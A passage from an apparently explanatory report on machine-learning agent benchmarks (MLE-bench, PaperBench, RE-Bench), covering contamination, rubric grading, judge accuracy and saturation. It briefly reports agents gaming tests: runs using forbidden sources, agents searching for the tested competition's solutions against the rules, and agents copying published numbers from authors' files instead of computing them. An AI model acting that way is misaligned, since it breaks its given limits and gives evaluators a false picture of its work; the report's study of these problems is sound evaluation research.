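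GPT-4o gained less from extra time than from extra attempts. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% in 24 hours to 11.8% in 100 hours. It won most of these medals in the first few hours and added others slowly. Its total sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with one that only looked better in its own checks. Six separate 24-hour attempts, totaling 144 hours, gave GPT-4o a pass@6 of 17.0%. Part of that advantage comes from the grader selecting the best of the six attempts, which it could not do for the single long run.

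### Had GPT-4o seen the answers before?

Contamination inflates a model's score when the model saw the tasks or their solutions in training. MLE-bench is clearly at risk because its competitions are public and winners often explain their methods on Kaggle afterwards. The rebuilt test sets add to the risk because they come from the competitions' training data, whose answers Kaggle had already published. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions, the first few rows of data from Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition, and it could reproduce several of the rows that follow. Titanic is not part of MLE-bench, but the result shows that models can memorise Kaggle data.

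In the first of two tests on GPT-4o, the team measured how familiar its base model was with each competition. They took the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, typically the winners' own accounts, and calculated the average probability the model gave to each successive piece of text. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. The team found no correlation between familiarity and performance, although GPT-4o should have done better in the more familiar competitions if memory had been driving its results.

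For the second test, MLE-bench rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide their origin, removing the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and all unnecessary text. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

MLE-bench also compared the medal-winning code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition. No file exceeded 60% similarity, the threshold for suspecting plagiarism.

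These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o won most of its medals by recalling whole solutions. They are less informative about smaller effects:

- The standard errors in the second test were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the disguise could have cost GPT-4o two points, about a quarter of its medals, without the test clearly showing it.
- The disguise was thin. The published example, on interactions between atoms, still contains the original file names and the technical name of the quantity to predict, which a model that knew the competition could recognise.
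- Familiarity is an indirect measure. A model may find a post easy to predict because it is conventionally written, and the test did not cover the data or the public code.
- Code comparison catches copied code but not a copied strategy that the agent has written out afresh.

A larger drop would not have been conclusive either, since a model can do worse on a disguised task just because the text is harder to follow. *ML2B* (2025) compared clear, structured descriptions with obfuscated ones on ten competitions. The structured versions gave better results in five, and the obfuscated ones led to format failures in five. *ML2B* attributes this to the structured versions being easier to understand rather than to memory.

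### What is known about newer models

Chan and colleagues say that their findings for GPT-4o do not guarantee anything about later models. Two later studies checked newer agents' output for copying. *MLE-STAR* (2025) compared solutions by an agent running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 25 top discussion posts from seven competitions. Another Gemini model judged every solution sufficiently different from the posts.

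*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a much larger comparison, with between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks for each of ten MLE-bench competitions. GPT-5 then rated how far a solution departed from the most similar ones. Solutions by agents running GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, were more novel than those of human medal winners but scored lower. If the agents had been reciting winning solutions, their work should have shown low novelty and high scores. This is the better evidence of the two, though it depends on a language model's judgement of novelty, and an agent could borrow one decisive idea and write the rest itself.

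Evidence from other benchmarks is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that recent base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. It also found that two recent Chinese models scored 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower on software tasks when the requirements or starting code were slightly changed. The paper did not test MLE-bench, but the 2024 result for GPT-4o is a poor guide to these newer models.

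Developers have also begun to train models on Kaggle competitions deliberately. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns competitions into tasks with the same kind of data layout and medal thresholds as MLE-bench. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) draws on finished Kaggle competitions and on MLE-Dojo. Such training contaminates MLE-bench unless developers first remove its 75 competitions. *MLExpert* (2026) used an exclusion list of existing tasks when choosing its training competitions. Even with those competitions excluded, the model has practised the same type of task that the benchmark tests. A higher medal rate would reflect real skill, but that skill may carry over less well to other engineering work.

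An agent with internet access can look up a competition's solution during the test instead of remembering it. MLE-bench's rules forbid this, but Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, note that several recent agents search the web for winning solutions to similar tasks, with no reported restriction on accessing solutions to the competition being tested. Others use knowledge bases that may contain those solutions. Excluding a competition by name is not always enough. For example, a gold-medal entry in the second edition of a prize competition for AI systems that solve mathematics problems reuses code from the first edition's winner. After complaints about such practices, MLE-bench's maintainers stopped accepting new results for its leaderboard.

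## How does PaperBench score the reproduction of a paper, and can anyone reach 100%?

PaperBench grades with a rubric because a machine learning paper usually reports many results from several experiments, and someone who tries to reproduce it may get some right and others wrong. A Kaggle competition, by contrast, ranks each submission by a single number.

### The papers and the task

Starace and colleagues chose from papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for special presentation. They excluded papers that lacked enough detail to rebuild the experiments or that needed several networked machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help with a rubric. One of the 20 papers proposes ways to forecast which examples a language model will start getting wrong after an update.

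The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the authors fill in missing details and mark some parts as out of scope. It does not see the rubric, so it must work out from the paper which experiments matter. It then submits a folder of code with a script that runs all of those experiments. The rules set no limit on time or computing power, but in the launch tests agents had one GPU and normally 12 hours.

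The testers allowed each script up to 12 hours on the fresh machine, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most ran few real experiments. Ten of the 646 runs used forbidden sources and received a score of 0.

### From 8,316 requirements to one score

A rubric is a tree. The top entry is that the submission has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and the next level lists those contributions. Each entry divides further until an expert could check it in less than 15 minutes. These smallest requirements, the leaves, are pass-or-fail. There are 8,316 of them across the 20 papers, with 69 in the shortest rubric and 1,963 in the longest. They come in three types:

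- **Code Development (3,674 leaves):** the source code correctly implements something, such as generating a certain model's predictions on a test set and grading them.
- **Execution (4,076 leaves):** the script actually carries out an experiment, such as testing a forecasting method on every combination of model and dataset in one of the paper's tables.
- **Result Match (566 leaves):** the outcome agrees with the paper's. This can be a pattern instead of an exact number, for instance that the forecasts get worse in every setup when one component is missing.

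Matching all the results would be enough to reproduce a paper. Starace and colleagues added the other two types of requirement to give partial credit, because otherwise an attempt with nearly correct code could score 0.

Every entry also has a weight, approved by the paper's author, that reflects its importance relative to its siblings. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the score at the top of the tree is the Replication Score.

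Suppose a small paper has a main experiment with weight 2 and a follow-up experiment with weight 1. The main experiment has two equally weighted leaves, one for the code and one for the result. A submission has the right code but gets the wrong result, so this branch scores 0.5. It meets every requirement of the follow-up experiment, which scores 1. The Replication Score is

(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

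The missing result alone removes a third of the total score, because it is half of a branch with two thirds of the weight. If the author had split the main experiment into 100 equal leaves, each would count for less than 1%. A score of 67% therefore does not mean that the submission met two thirds of the leaves. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the scores on the 20 papers, so a paper with 69 leaves counts as much as one with 1,963.

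### The launch results

Starace and colleagues used two scaffolds. BasicAgent lets the model stop whenever it considers itself finished. IterativeAgent removes that option and prompts the model to take one step at a time. The table shows the main results in percent, with the best human attempts for comparison:

| Model and scaffold | Replication Score | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
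|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The other four models scored 6% or less with BasicAgent. Nearly all of the agents' credit came from code that looked correct to the judge. They seldom got the experiments to run and almost never matched a result. In the logs, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, saying it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve.

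Whether o1 or Claude scored higher depended on the scaffold. The IterativeAgent scaffold raised o1's score by 11 points and lowered Claude's by 5, possibly because its prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Scores also varied a lot between runs. On one paper, o3-mini's three attempts with IterativeAgent scored 68%, 54% and 14%.

### What the PhDs achieved

For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning and had passed a technical test. The baseline covered four papers, with three independent attempts at each, and participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about. They had the same materials as the agents and usually the same kind of graphics processor. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but not the papers' original code.

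The participants worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, the team graded the three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one. It tracked working hours with timesheets, including time when participants' experiments ran unattended. One of the four extended attempts ended after 24 hours, so the 48-hour result covers three papers. Participants scored 41.4% on these papers, compared with 26.6% for o1.

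The agent led early on. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then hardly improved, while the participants' scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still working through the paper. The participants took the lead after 24 hours. RE-Bench showed the same pattern, though its experts caught up within a working day.

The human score of 41.4% is closer to what a strong expert would score than a typical one, because it is the best of three attempts, while o1's score is an average over repeated runs. This difference favours the humans, whereas on RE-Bench, taking the best of several attempts mostly helped the agents.

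Scores also depend on which papers are included. In 12-hour IterativeAgent runs, o1 averaged 20.0% on these three papers and 24.4% on all 20. We can't infer from this how people would have done on the other 17, so an agent's 20-paper average is not directly comparable with the human score.

The best human attempts met only 8.9% of the Result Match requirements by weight, so an agent can outscore the experts on PaperBench while failing to reproduce most of a paper's findings.

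### Would the authors' own code score 100%?

None of the launch attempts came near a full score, and Starace and colleagues do not expect the original authors' code to reach one either. They found that published code is often incomplete or contains bugs, and it lacks the single script that PaperBench requires. An author with enough time could fix these problems. The clearest way to find the highest score achievable in practice would be to ask the original authors for complete submissions and grade them like any others.

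A flawless submission could still lose points because of grading errors. The judge, a language model, grades one leaf at a time by reading the paper, the requirement and the submission's files. If the files are too long to read together, it ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten, so it could mark a requirement as failed because the relevant code is in a file it didn't read. Grading one submission cost about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with the team's estimate of about $1,200 for 12 hours of work by a human grader.

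To check the judge, the team had experts grade partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared the decisions. The o3-mini judge had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the requirements the judge passed that really were met.
- **Recall** is the share of the requirements really met that the judge passed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

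If a submission meets 100 requirements and the judge marks 100 as met, 83 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.83. Perfect agreement would give an F1 of 1, and a judge that guessed at random scored 0.49. The o3-mini judge scored 0.94 on Result Match, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. The Code Development score is presumably lowest because it is hard to tell whether code is correct just by reading it.

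How such errors affect a score depends on their direction. Suppose a submission truly meets a share t of the requirements, all equally weighted. The judge passes a met requirement with probability r and an unmet one with probability f. The expected score is then

measured score = t × r + (1 − t) × f

In a hypothetical example, a strict judge has r = 0.85 and f = 0.05, and a lenient one has r = 0.98 and f = 0.40.

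| True share met | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 63% |
| 70% | 61% | 81% |
| 90% | 77% | 92% |
| 100% | 85% | 98% |

With the strict judge, even a perfect submission scores only 85%. With the lenient one, a submission that meets 40% of the requirements scores 63%. Both judges also shrink the difference between a very good submission and a perfect one, from 10 points to eight with the strict judge and six with the lenient one.

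Several weak agents scored below 5% at launch, which suggests that the judge rarely passes work that is missing altogether. Most of its wrong passes probably involve code that looks right but contains a subtle mistake. If so, the problem may grow as agents improve, because their remaining mistakes will be harder to notice.

Related benchmarks have similar problems. *Paper2Code* (2025) had a language model rate code repositories from 1 to 5 with only the paper for comparison. The original authors' repositories averaged about 4.8 and those generated by the PaperCoder system about 4.7, which left almost no room to show improvement. When the judge could also see the authors' code, PaperCoder's average fell to between 3.7 and 3.8. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark for replicating social science studies, scores from two judge models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, correlated at only 0.403.

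Starace and colleagues expect automated judges to improve. A better judge would make PaperBench scores more accurate, but the new scores would be hard to compare with older ones unless someone regraded the old submissions.

### Code-Dev is a different test

PaperBench estimates that a single 12-hour attempt by o1 at one paper costs $400 in model usage, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, before grading. PaperBench Code-Dev, a version released to lower the cost, grades only the Code Development requirements and skips running the code on a fresh machine. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

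Code-Dev scores are much higher than full scores and predict them poorly. For o1, the correlation between the two was 0.48, so differences in Code-Dev scores account for only about 23% of the variation in full scores. On the team's fitted line for o1, a Code-Dev score of 70% corresponds to about 37% on the full benchmark. Code-Dev also includes only the type of requirement that the judge grades least accurately.

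Researchers often refer to both PaperBench and its code-only version, Code-Dev, as "PaperBench". The abstract of *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports a gain of 10.9% "on PaperBench", but the results are the best of three attempts at five papers from Code-Dev. The best average, 60.3%, is below the PhDs' 72.4% on the code-only part of the benchmark, but would look far above expert level next to their overall score of 41.4%.

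*DeepCode* (2025) uses the correct human number but draws a stronger conclusion than the data support. Its agent averaged 75.9% on the three papers, against 72.4% for the best human attempts, which the paper presents as surpassing experts. The difference of 3.5 points is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 4.5. The comparison also favors the humans in one way, because theirs is a best-of-three score while the agent's is an average. But it disadvantages them in another, because they were working on the full task and spent some of their time getting experiments to run. They could have written more code if only the code had counted.

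A later system, *DeepRepro* (2026), also exceeds the human score on Code-Dev. These results are good evidence that agents can write code covering most of what a paper describes, but they don't show whether the code would produce the paper's findings.

### When the reference is a published result

PaperBench treats the published paper as correct, but many published results are difficult to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites one long-running effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 Papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a much larger exercise in which participants used coding agents to check papers from the 2026 conference. They fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers, and their attempts contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23% of the papers. The results of this exercise are weaker evidence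 against the papers, because some attempts lacked the necessary data or code, or tested a claim only on a small scale.

PaperBench reduces this risk by choosing well-documented papers and asking their authors for clarifications, but two correct runs of the same experiment can still differ because of random starting values, software versions or hardware. *RECLAIM* shows how often this may matter. It gives agents 100 papers from a 2025 conference and asks them to reproduce one central number from each, within a set tolerance. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 runs. In another 76, they followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same hardware, so they cannot tell whether the agent, chance or the paper caused the mismatch. PaperBench is probably less sensitive to this variation where it requires a pattern, such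 as one method beating another.

*RECLAIM* also shows how much harder it is to reproduce a paper without the authors' code. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers that had released code, data and trained models. Without code, as in PaperBench's setup, the best rate was 15%. The team did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models, to save money, so these rates do not describe the strongest agents of 2026. The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

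An agent can also match a published result without following the paper's method, because the paper gives the number it should get. In nine *RECLAIM* runs, the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of producing it. PaperBench's fresh-machine run makes this easier to detect, but code can still run and give a plausible number while implementing a different method. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains a model with rewards that require more than a perfect copy of the published plot. The replication must also be faithful to the paper and follow good scientific practice. The model that writes the rubric never sees the plot, so the rubric can't reward matching the plot's exact values.

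*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured such departures directly by comparing agents' code with 1,491 specific claims from 30 papers, without running the code. Each claim was scored from 0, for absent or contradictory code, to 1, for a faithful implementation. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the PaperCoder scaffold, averaged 0.301. Agents did best on single values, such as a training setting, and worst on experimental procedures, where several choices all have to be right. A language model did this grading too, and human checkers agreed with about 87% of a sample of its scores. Most disagreements were over whether a method's core was incomplete or missing.

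PaperBench scores agents against a paper's published results, so an agent that found an error in the paper or a better method would earn no extra credit. It could even lose points for not reproducing the published finding. Newer models may also have been trained on the original code, which is online for almost all 20 papers. Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have affected the models they tested, but expected it to become a problem later.

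### What PaperBenchX changes

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to other sciences. UniPat AI, which is not connected with PaperBench's developers, built 93 tasks from papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Each task covers one key experiment instead of a whole paper, and the agent usually has to run it in specialised simulation software. The median time limit is seven hours.

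As in PaperBench, the agent doesn't see the rubric, and the testers rerun its submission from scratch. The most useful change is a check on whether the top score can be reached. For every task, an expert first built a private solution and ran it on a clean copy of the final system, within the same kind of resource limits. The team also graded deliberately good, partial and invalid solutions to check that the rubric told them apart, and two other experts reviewed each task. These checks make it much more likely that an agent fails because of its own shortcomings and not because a requirement is impossible. Preparing the tasks took more than 1,000 hours of expert work.

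Wu and colleagues count a task as fully reproduced when the score exceeds 90%, which leaves room for small grading errors. They tested ten combinations of model and scaffold. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's Codex scaffold, averaged 59.1% but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came close, with 58.2% and 12 tasks. For 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction.

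The agents scored lowest at the last stage, averaging 63% for building the scientific model, 62% for running it and 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On one task about a component that guides light onto a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulations but 41.9% for the final stage, because the simulated device did not perform as the paper described. Grading only the code would not have revealed that problem.

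The grading still relies partly on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and partly on automatic checks of units, file formats and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the ten agents. Its fourth-place finish shows no obvious sign that it favoured its own work, but a single ranking can't rule out a smaller bias.

The private solutions show that an expert can complete each task, but not how many experts would manage it in seven hours or what the others would score. The average of 59% therefore measures how far agents are from a complete reproduction, but not whether they are ahead of or behind a competent scientist given the same time.

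## How quickly have these benchmarks saturated since 2024?

MLE-bench shows the largest documented rise. The best medal rate went from 16.9% at launch in October 2024 to 78.2% two years later. On RE-Bench, agents have passed the average expert, while published scores on the full PaperBench are still below those of the human participants.

### Two years of MLE-bench results

The official leaderboard, which Chan and colleagues maintain, covers the first part of the rise. Later results come from papers about individual systems. *ScienceFlow* (2026) presents an agent for long research tasks. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HMA, a method in which two models take turns on the same task. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that keeps a record of what is limiting its solution. The paper also lists earlier published results.

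All results in this table cover the full set of 75 competitions:

| Date | Model and scaffold | Hours | Medal rate (%) | Source | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | o1-preview, AIDE | 24 | 16.9 | Chan and colleagues | |
| May 2025 | o3, AIRA-dojo | 24 | 31.6 | Chan and colleagues | |
| Sep 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, InternAgent | 12 | 36.4 | Chan and colleagues | Half the usual time |
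| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Famou-Agent | 24 | 43.6 | Chan and colleagues | |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Famou-Agent 2.0 | 24 | 59.6 | Chan and colleagues | |
| Feb 2026 | Four models together, Disarray | 24 | 77.8 | Chan and colleagues | Not comparable: known leakage of test answers |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, Famou-Agent 2.0 | 24 | 64.4 | Chen and colleagues | |
| Jun 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, MLEvolve | 12 | 65.3 | Chen and colleagues | Half the usual time |
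| Aug 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, ScienceFlow | 24 | 70.2 | *ScienceFlow* | |
| Oct 2026 | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, HMA | 6 | 78.2 | Li and colleagues | A quarter of the usual time |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, Pro² Agent | 24 | 70.7 | Chen and colleagues | One run only |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, Pro² Agent | 48 | 76.0 | Chen and colleagues | Not comparable: one run, twice the usual time |

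The February 2026 figure of 64.4% is no longer the record. Chen and colleagues call their 76.0% the highest medal rate reported on the complete benchmark, but HMA had scored 78.2% a month earlier in an eighth of the time.

The record rose fastest at the end of 2025, by 23 points between September and December. From February to October 2026, it rose by another 14 points. Progress may not have slowed, because there were fewer competitions left to win. The share of competitions without a medal fell by more than a third in those eight months.

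Even the unmarked rows are not a controlled comparison. MLE-bench recommends 24 hours, one A10 graphics processor and at least three runs, but it does not require that hardware or time limit. MLEvolve used an H200, a much faster chip, and a system called MARS+ used two H100s to reach 62.7%. HMA used a single A10 but could also call on two strong models, and the time limit does not reflect how much that cost.

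The table may also understate what the newest models can do. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a separate programming task, but their MLE-bench results come from older models.

Official results end in early 2026, and a notice dated 24 April paused new submissions. The maintainers plan to repair the faulty competitions, archive the current leaderboard and start a new one with separate version numbers. Until then, each team chooses its own hardware, time limit and outside sources of knowledge.

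Scores on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 low-complexity competitions, are higher and easier to misread. HMA, for example, reaches 84.8%. An unmerged leaderboard submission, warlockee (2026), *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, reports 20 medals in 22 competitions from a single run, but its list replaces Lite's New York taxi competition with Spaceship Titanic, which is not part of Lite. Orze won no medal in the taxi competition, which the submission attributes to a fault in the grader. On the official list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

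### Fewer results for RE-Bench and PaperBench

The published results for the other two benchmarks do not form a continuous series. They use different measures or different parts of the benchmark:

| Date | Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RE-Bench | Best launch agent | 64 hours, best-of-k | Average score of about 0.6 | The Cognitive Revolution |
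| 2025 | RE-Bench | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 hours, six tasks | 24th percentile of experts | METR |
| 2025 | RE-Bench | DeepSeek-R1 | 16 hours, six tasks | 28th percentile of experts | METR |
| 2026 | RE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Pass-or-fail scoring | 97% pass rate | Stanford AIMS Lab |
| 2025 | PaperBench | o1, IterativeAgent | 36 hours, 20 papers | 26.0% | Starace and colleagues |
| 2025 | PaperBench Code-Dev | DeepCode | Code only, three papers | 75.9% | *DeepCode* |
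| 2026 | PaperBench | GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, AiScientist | 20 papers | 33.7% and 30.5%, one score per model | *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering* |

The four RE-Bench results cannot be compared directly with one another, and developers do not always publish a figure. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved on its predecessor in machine learning research, but considered it too inconsistent to reach the company's threshold.

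The full 20-paper scores are the ones to compare with PaperBench's launch results. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested the AiScientist scaffold with two models and gained 10 and 11 points over the best baseline scaffold. The better result, 33.7%, is about eight points above o1's best score from launch. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, so the best score achievable today could be considerably higher. One full evaluation costs about $832, which the paper describes as an obstacle to repeating it at scale.

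### A statistical definition of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation without reference to people. A benchmark is saturated when two conditions hold:

1. The scores of the best models are too close together to tell the models apart statistically.
2. Those scores are near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow.

If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, all the leading models may stay at 30% until someone develops a new kind of model that scores 60%.

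To measure the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues take the highest score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, written as fractions between 0 and 1. For a test with n items, the standard error of a score s is approximately

SE(s) = √[s(1 − s) / √n]

They then divide the gap between the two scores by its combined standard error and convert the result to an index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²]

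saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high. Their standard error formula divides by the square root of n instead of the usual n, because a few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise seem almost perfectly precise.

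The study covers 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, none of them RE-Bench, MLE-bench or PaperBench. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, and very high saturation in 14. It also looked for properties that go together with saturation:

- **Age:** 42.9% of benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend is modest and not statistically significant, so the claim in the paper's abstract that saturation increases with age is stronger than this comparison supports.
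- **Expert curation:** Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues still treat this with caution because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.
- **Hidden test data:** Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference. There were only eight private benchmarks to compare with 52 public ones, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.
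- **Size:** Larger tests were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, which gives a larger test a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap in scores.

The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the top three models instead of the top five, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 48% remained in the same category. Changing how the formula treats test size left 18% to 23% in the same category.

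### Is MLE-bench saturated?

MLE-bench has no single expert score to pass. By October 2025, Famou-Agent was beating the median human team in 51.6% of competitions. In December 2025, the best systems began to win medals in more than half of them. HMA now beats the median team in 90.7% of competitions.

Scores are still some way below the maximum. A medal rate of 78.2% corresponds to about 59 of the 75 competitions, and only 53.8% of HMA's attempts earned gold.

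To see whether the leading models can still be told apart, the most useful data come from Li and colleagues, who ran five models under the same conditions. Each model used its developer's own scaffold and had six hours and one A10 per competition. The team ran every competition three times:

| Model | Lite, 22 competitions (%) | Medium complexity, 38 (%) | High complexity, 15 (%) | All 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
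| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 46.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.3 | 69.3 | 46.7 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.3 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 61.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.3 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 54.5 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 33.3 |

Putting the first and last overall scores into the formula gives a saturation index of 0.04, which is low. But the last model is much weaker than the others, and the result changes when the comparison leaves it out:

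| Scores compared | Highest (%) | Lowest (%) | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 72.4 | 33.3 | 0.04 |
| Four strongest models | 72.4 | 54.2 | 0.53 |
| Three strongest models | 72.4 | 61.3 | 0.78 |
| Four strongest models, Lite only | 80.3 | 77.3 | 0.99 |
| Five best systems | 78.2 | 70.2 | 0.86 |

The last row compares HMA, Pro² Agent, Opus 5 alone, AIBuildAI-2 and ScienceFlow. AIBuildAI-2, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, scored 70.7%. These five systems had different hardware and time limits, so their index is only a rough guide.

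Repeated runs suggest that MLE-bench can still separate the strongest models, although an index of 0.78 for the top three suggests it hardly can. Opus 5 scored 72.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.0%, with reported margins of 1.6 and 1.3 points. If these margins are standard errors, as MLE-bench recommends, the 4.4-point difference is about 2.1 times its own standard error, just enough to be statistically significant.

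The two methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. Repeated runs show whether Opus 5 would beat GPT-5.6 Sol again on the same 75 competitions, and it probably would. The index treats those competitions as a small sample, which is more relevant to judging which model would do better on new ones. With only 75 competitions, that remains uncertain.

The three complexity levels also differ greatly in how saturated they are. Lite is close to saturated for the strong models, since four of them score within three points of each other at around 80%. It also contains some of the benchmark's weakest competitions. In one, the task is to predict whether people will get the free pizza they request online, but a data field gives away the answer. In three others, the best and median human scores are almost the same, so a tiny change in an agent's score can decide whether it gets a medal.

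Most of the remaining information comes from the medium-complexity competitions, where Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by nearly nine points and Kimi K3 by more than 32.

Scores on the high-complexity competitions appeared to stagnate for most of 2026. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, AIBuildAI and MLEvolve all averaged 46.7%, or seven of the 15 competitions. HMA then reached 62.2% by combining Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

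### Are RE-Bench and PaperBench saturated?

On RE-Bench, agents already outperformed the experts on short time budgets in 2024. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the experts' eight-hour average in nearly every attempt.

At a 97% pass rate, the pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench has almost no room left to show improvement. The original scores can still rise on open-ended tasks such as the kernel task, but the results in the table do not show whether today's strongest models still differ in those scores.

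Even with better data, the saturation index would be a poor tool for RE-Bench. With seven tasks and a leading pass rate of 97%, the index would fall below 0.3, the upper limit for "low" saturation, only if the fifth-best model scored about 62% or less. A much smaller gap between the top model and the fifth could be meaningful if each model attempted every task many times.

On PaperBench, by contrast, the best full score in the table is 33.7%, below the 41.4% that human participants reached, though the participants attempted only three of the 20 papers. DeepCode's higher score is for code only.

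The two AiScientist scores, 33.7% and 30.5%, also show why the second condition in Akhtar and colleagues' definition is necessary. If the best and fifth-best models had these scores, the index would be 0.99 with each paper counted as one item, but about two thirds of the rubric, by weight, would be unmet. The benchmark would be stagnated, and a better model could clearly outscore the others at any time.

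### Better models, better scaffolds or more time?

Of the three, only MLE-bench has enough results to compare these causes, because several teams have tested one scaffold with different models or one model in different scaffolds. The comparisons are imperfect, since developers often change the scaffold or the hardware at the same time.

A new model in an unchanged scaffold has usually added a few points, and occasionally far more:

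| Scaffold | Earlier model | Later model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famou-Agent 2.0, 24 hours | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 59.6% | Gemini 3 Pro: 64.4% | 4.9 |
| MLEvolve, 12 hours | Gemini 3 Pro: 61.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 65.3% | 4.0 |
| R&D-Agent, 24 hours | o1-preview: 22.4% | o3 with GPT-4.1: 30.2% | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek's own scaffold, 6 hours | V4-Flash-Preview: 33.3% | V4.1-Flash: 61.3% | 28.0 |

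Scaffolds also produced large gains, especially in 2025. Famou-Agent scored 43.6% in October and its second version scored 59.6% in December, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro with 24 hours to run. DeepSeek-R1 scored seven points higher in InternAgent than in ML-Master. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* compared ways of searching for better solutions and of modifying existing ones, and the best combination raised the medal rate on Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%.

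Some scaffolds also use knowledge from outside the run, which makes their contribution harder to interpret. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent called HASTE won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started from nothing, and in 77.3% after several phases of storing skills for later use. The second result came from a whole series of attempts, so it is not comparable with a normal 24-hour run.

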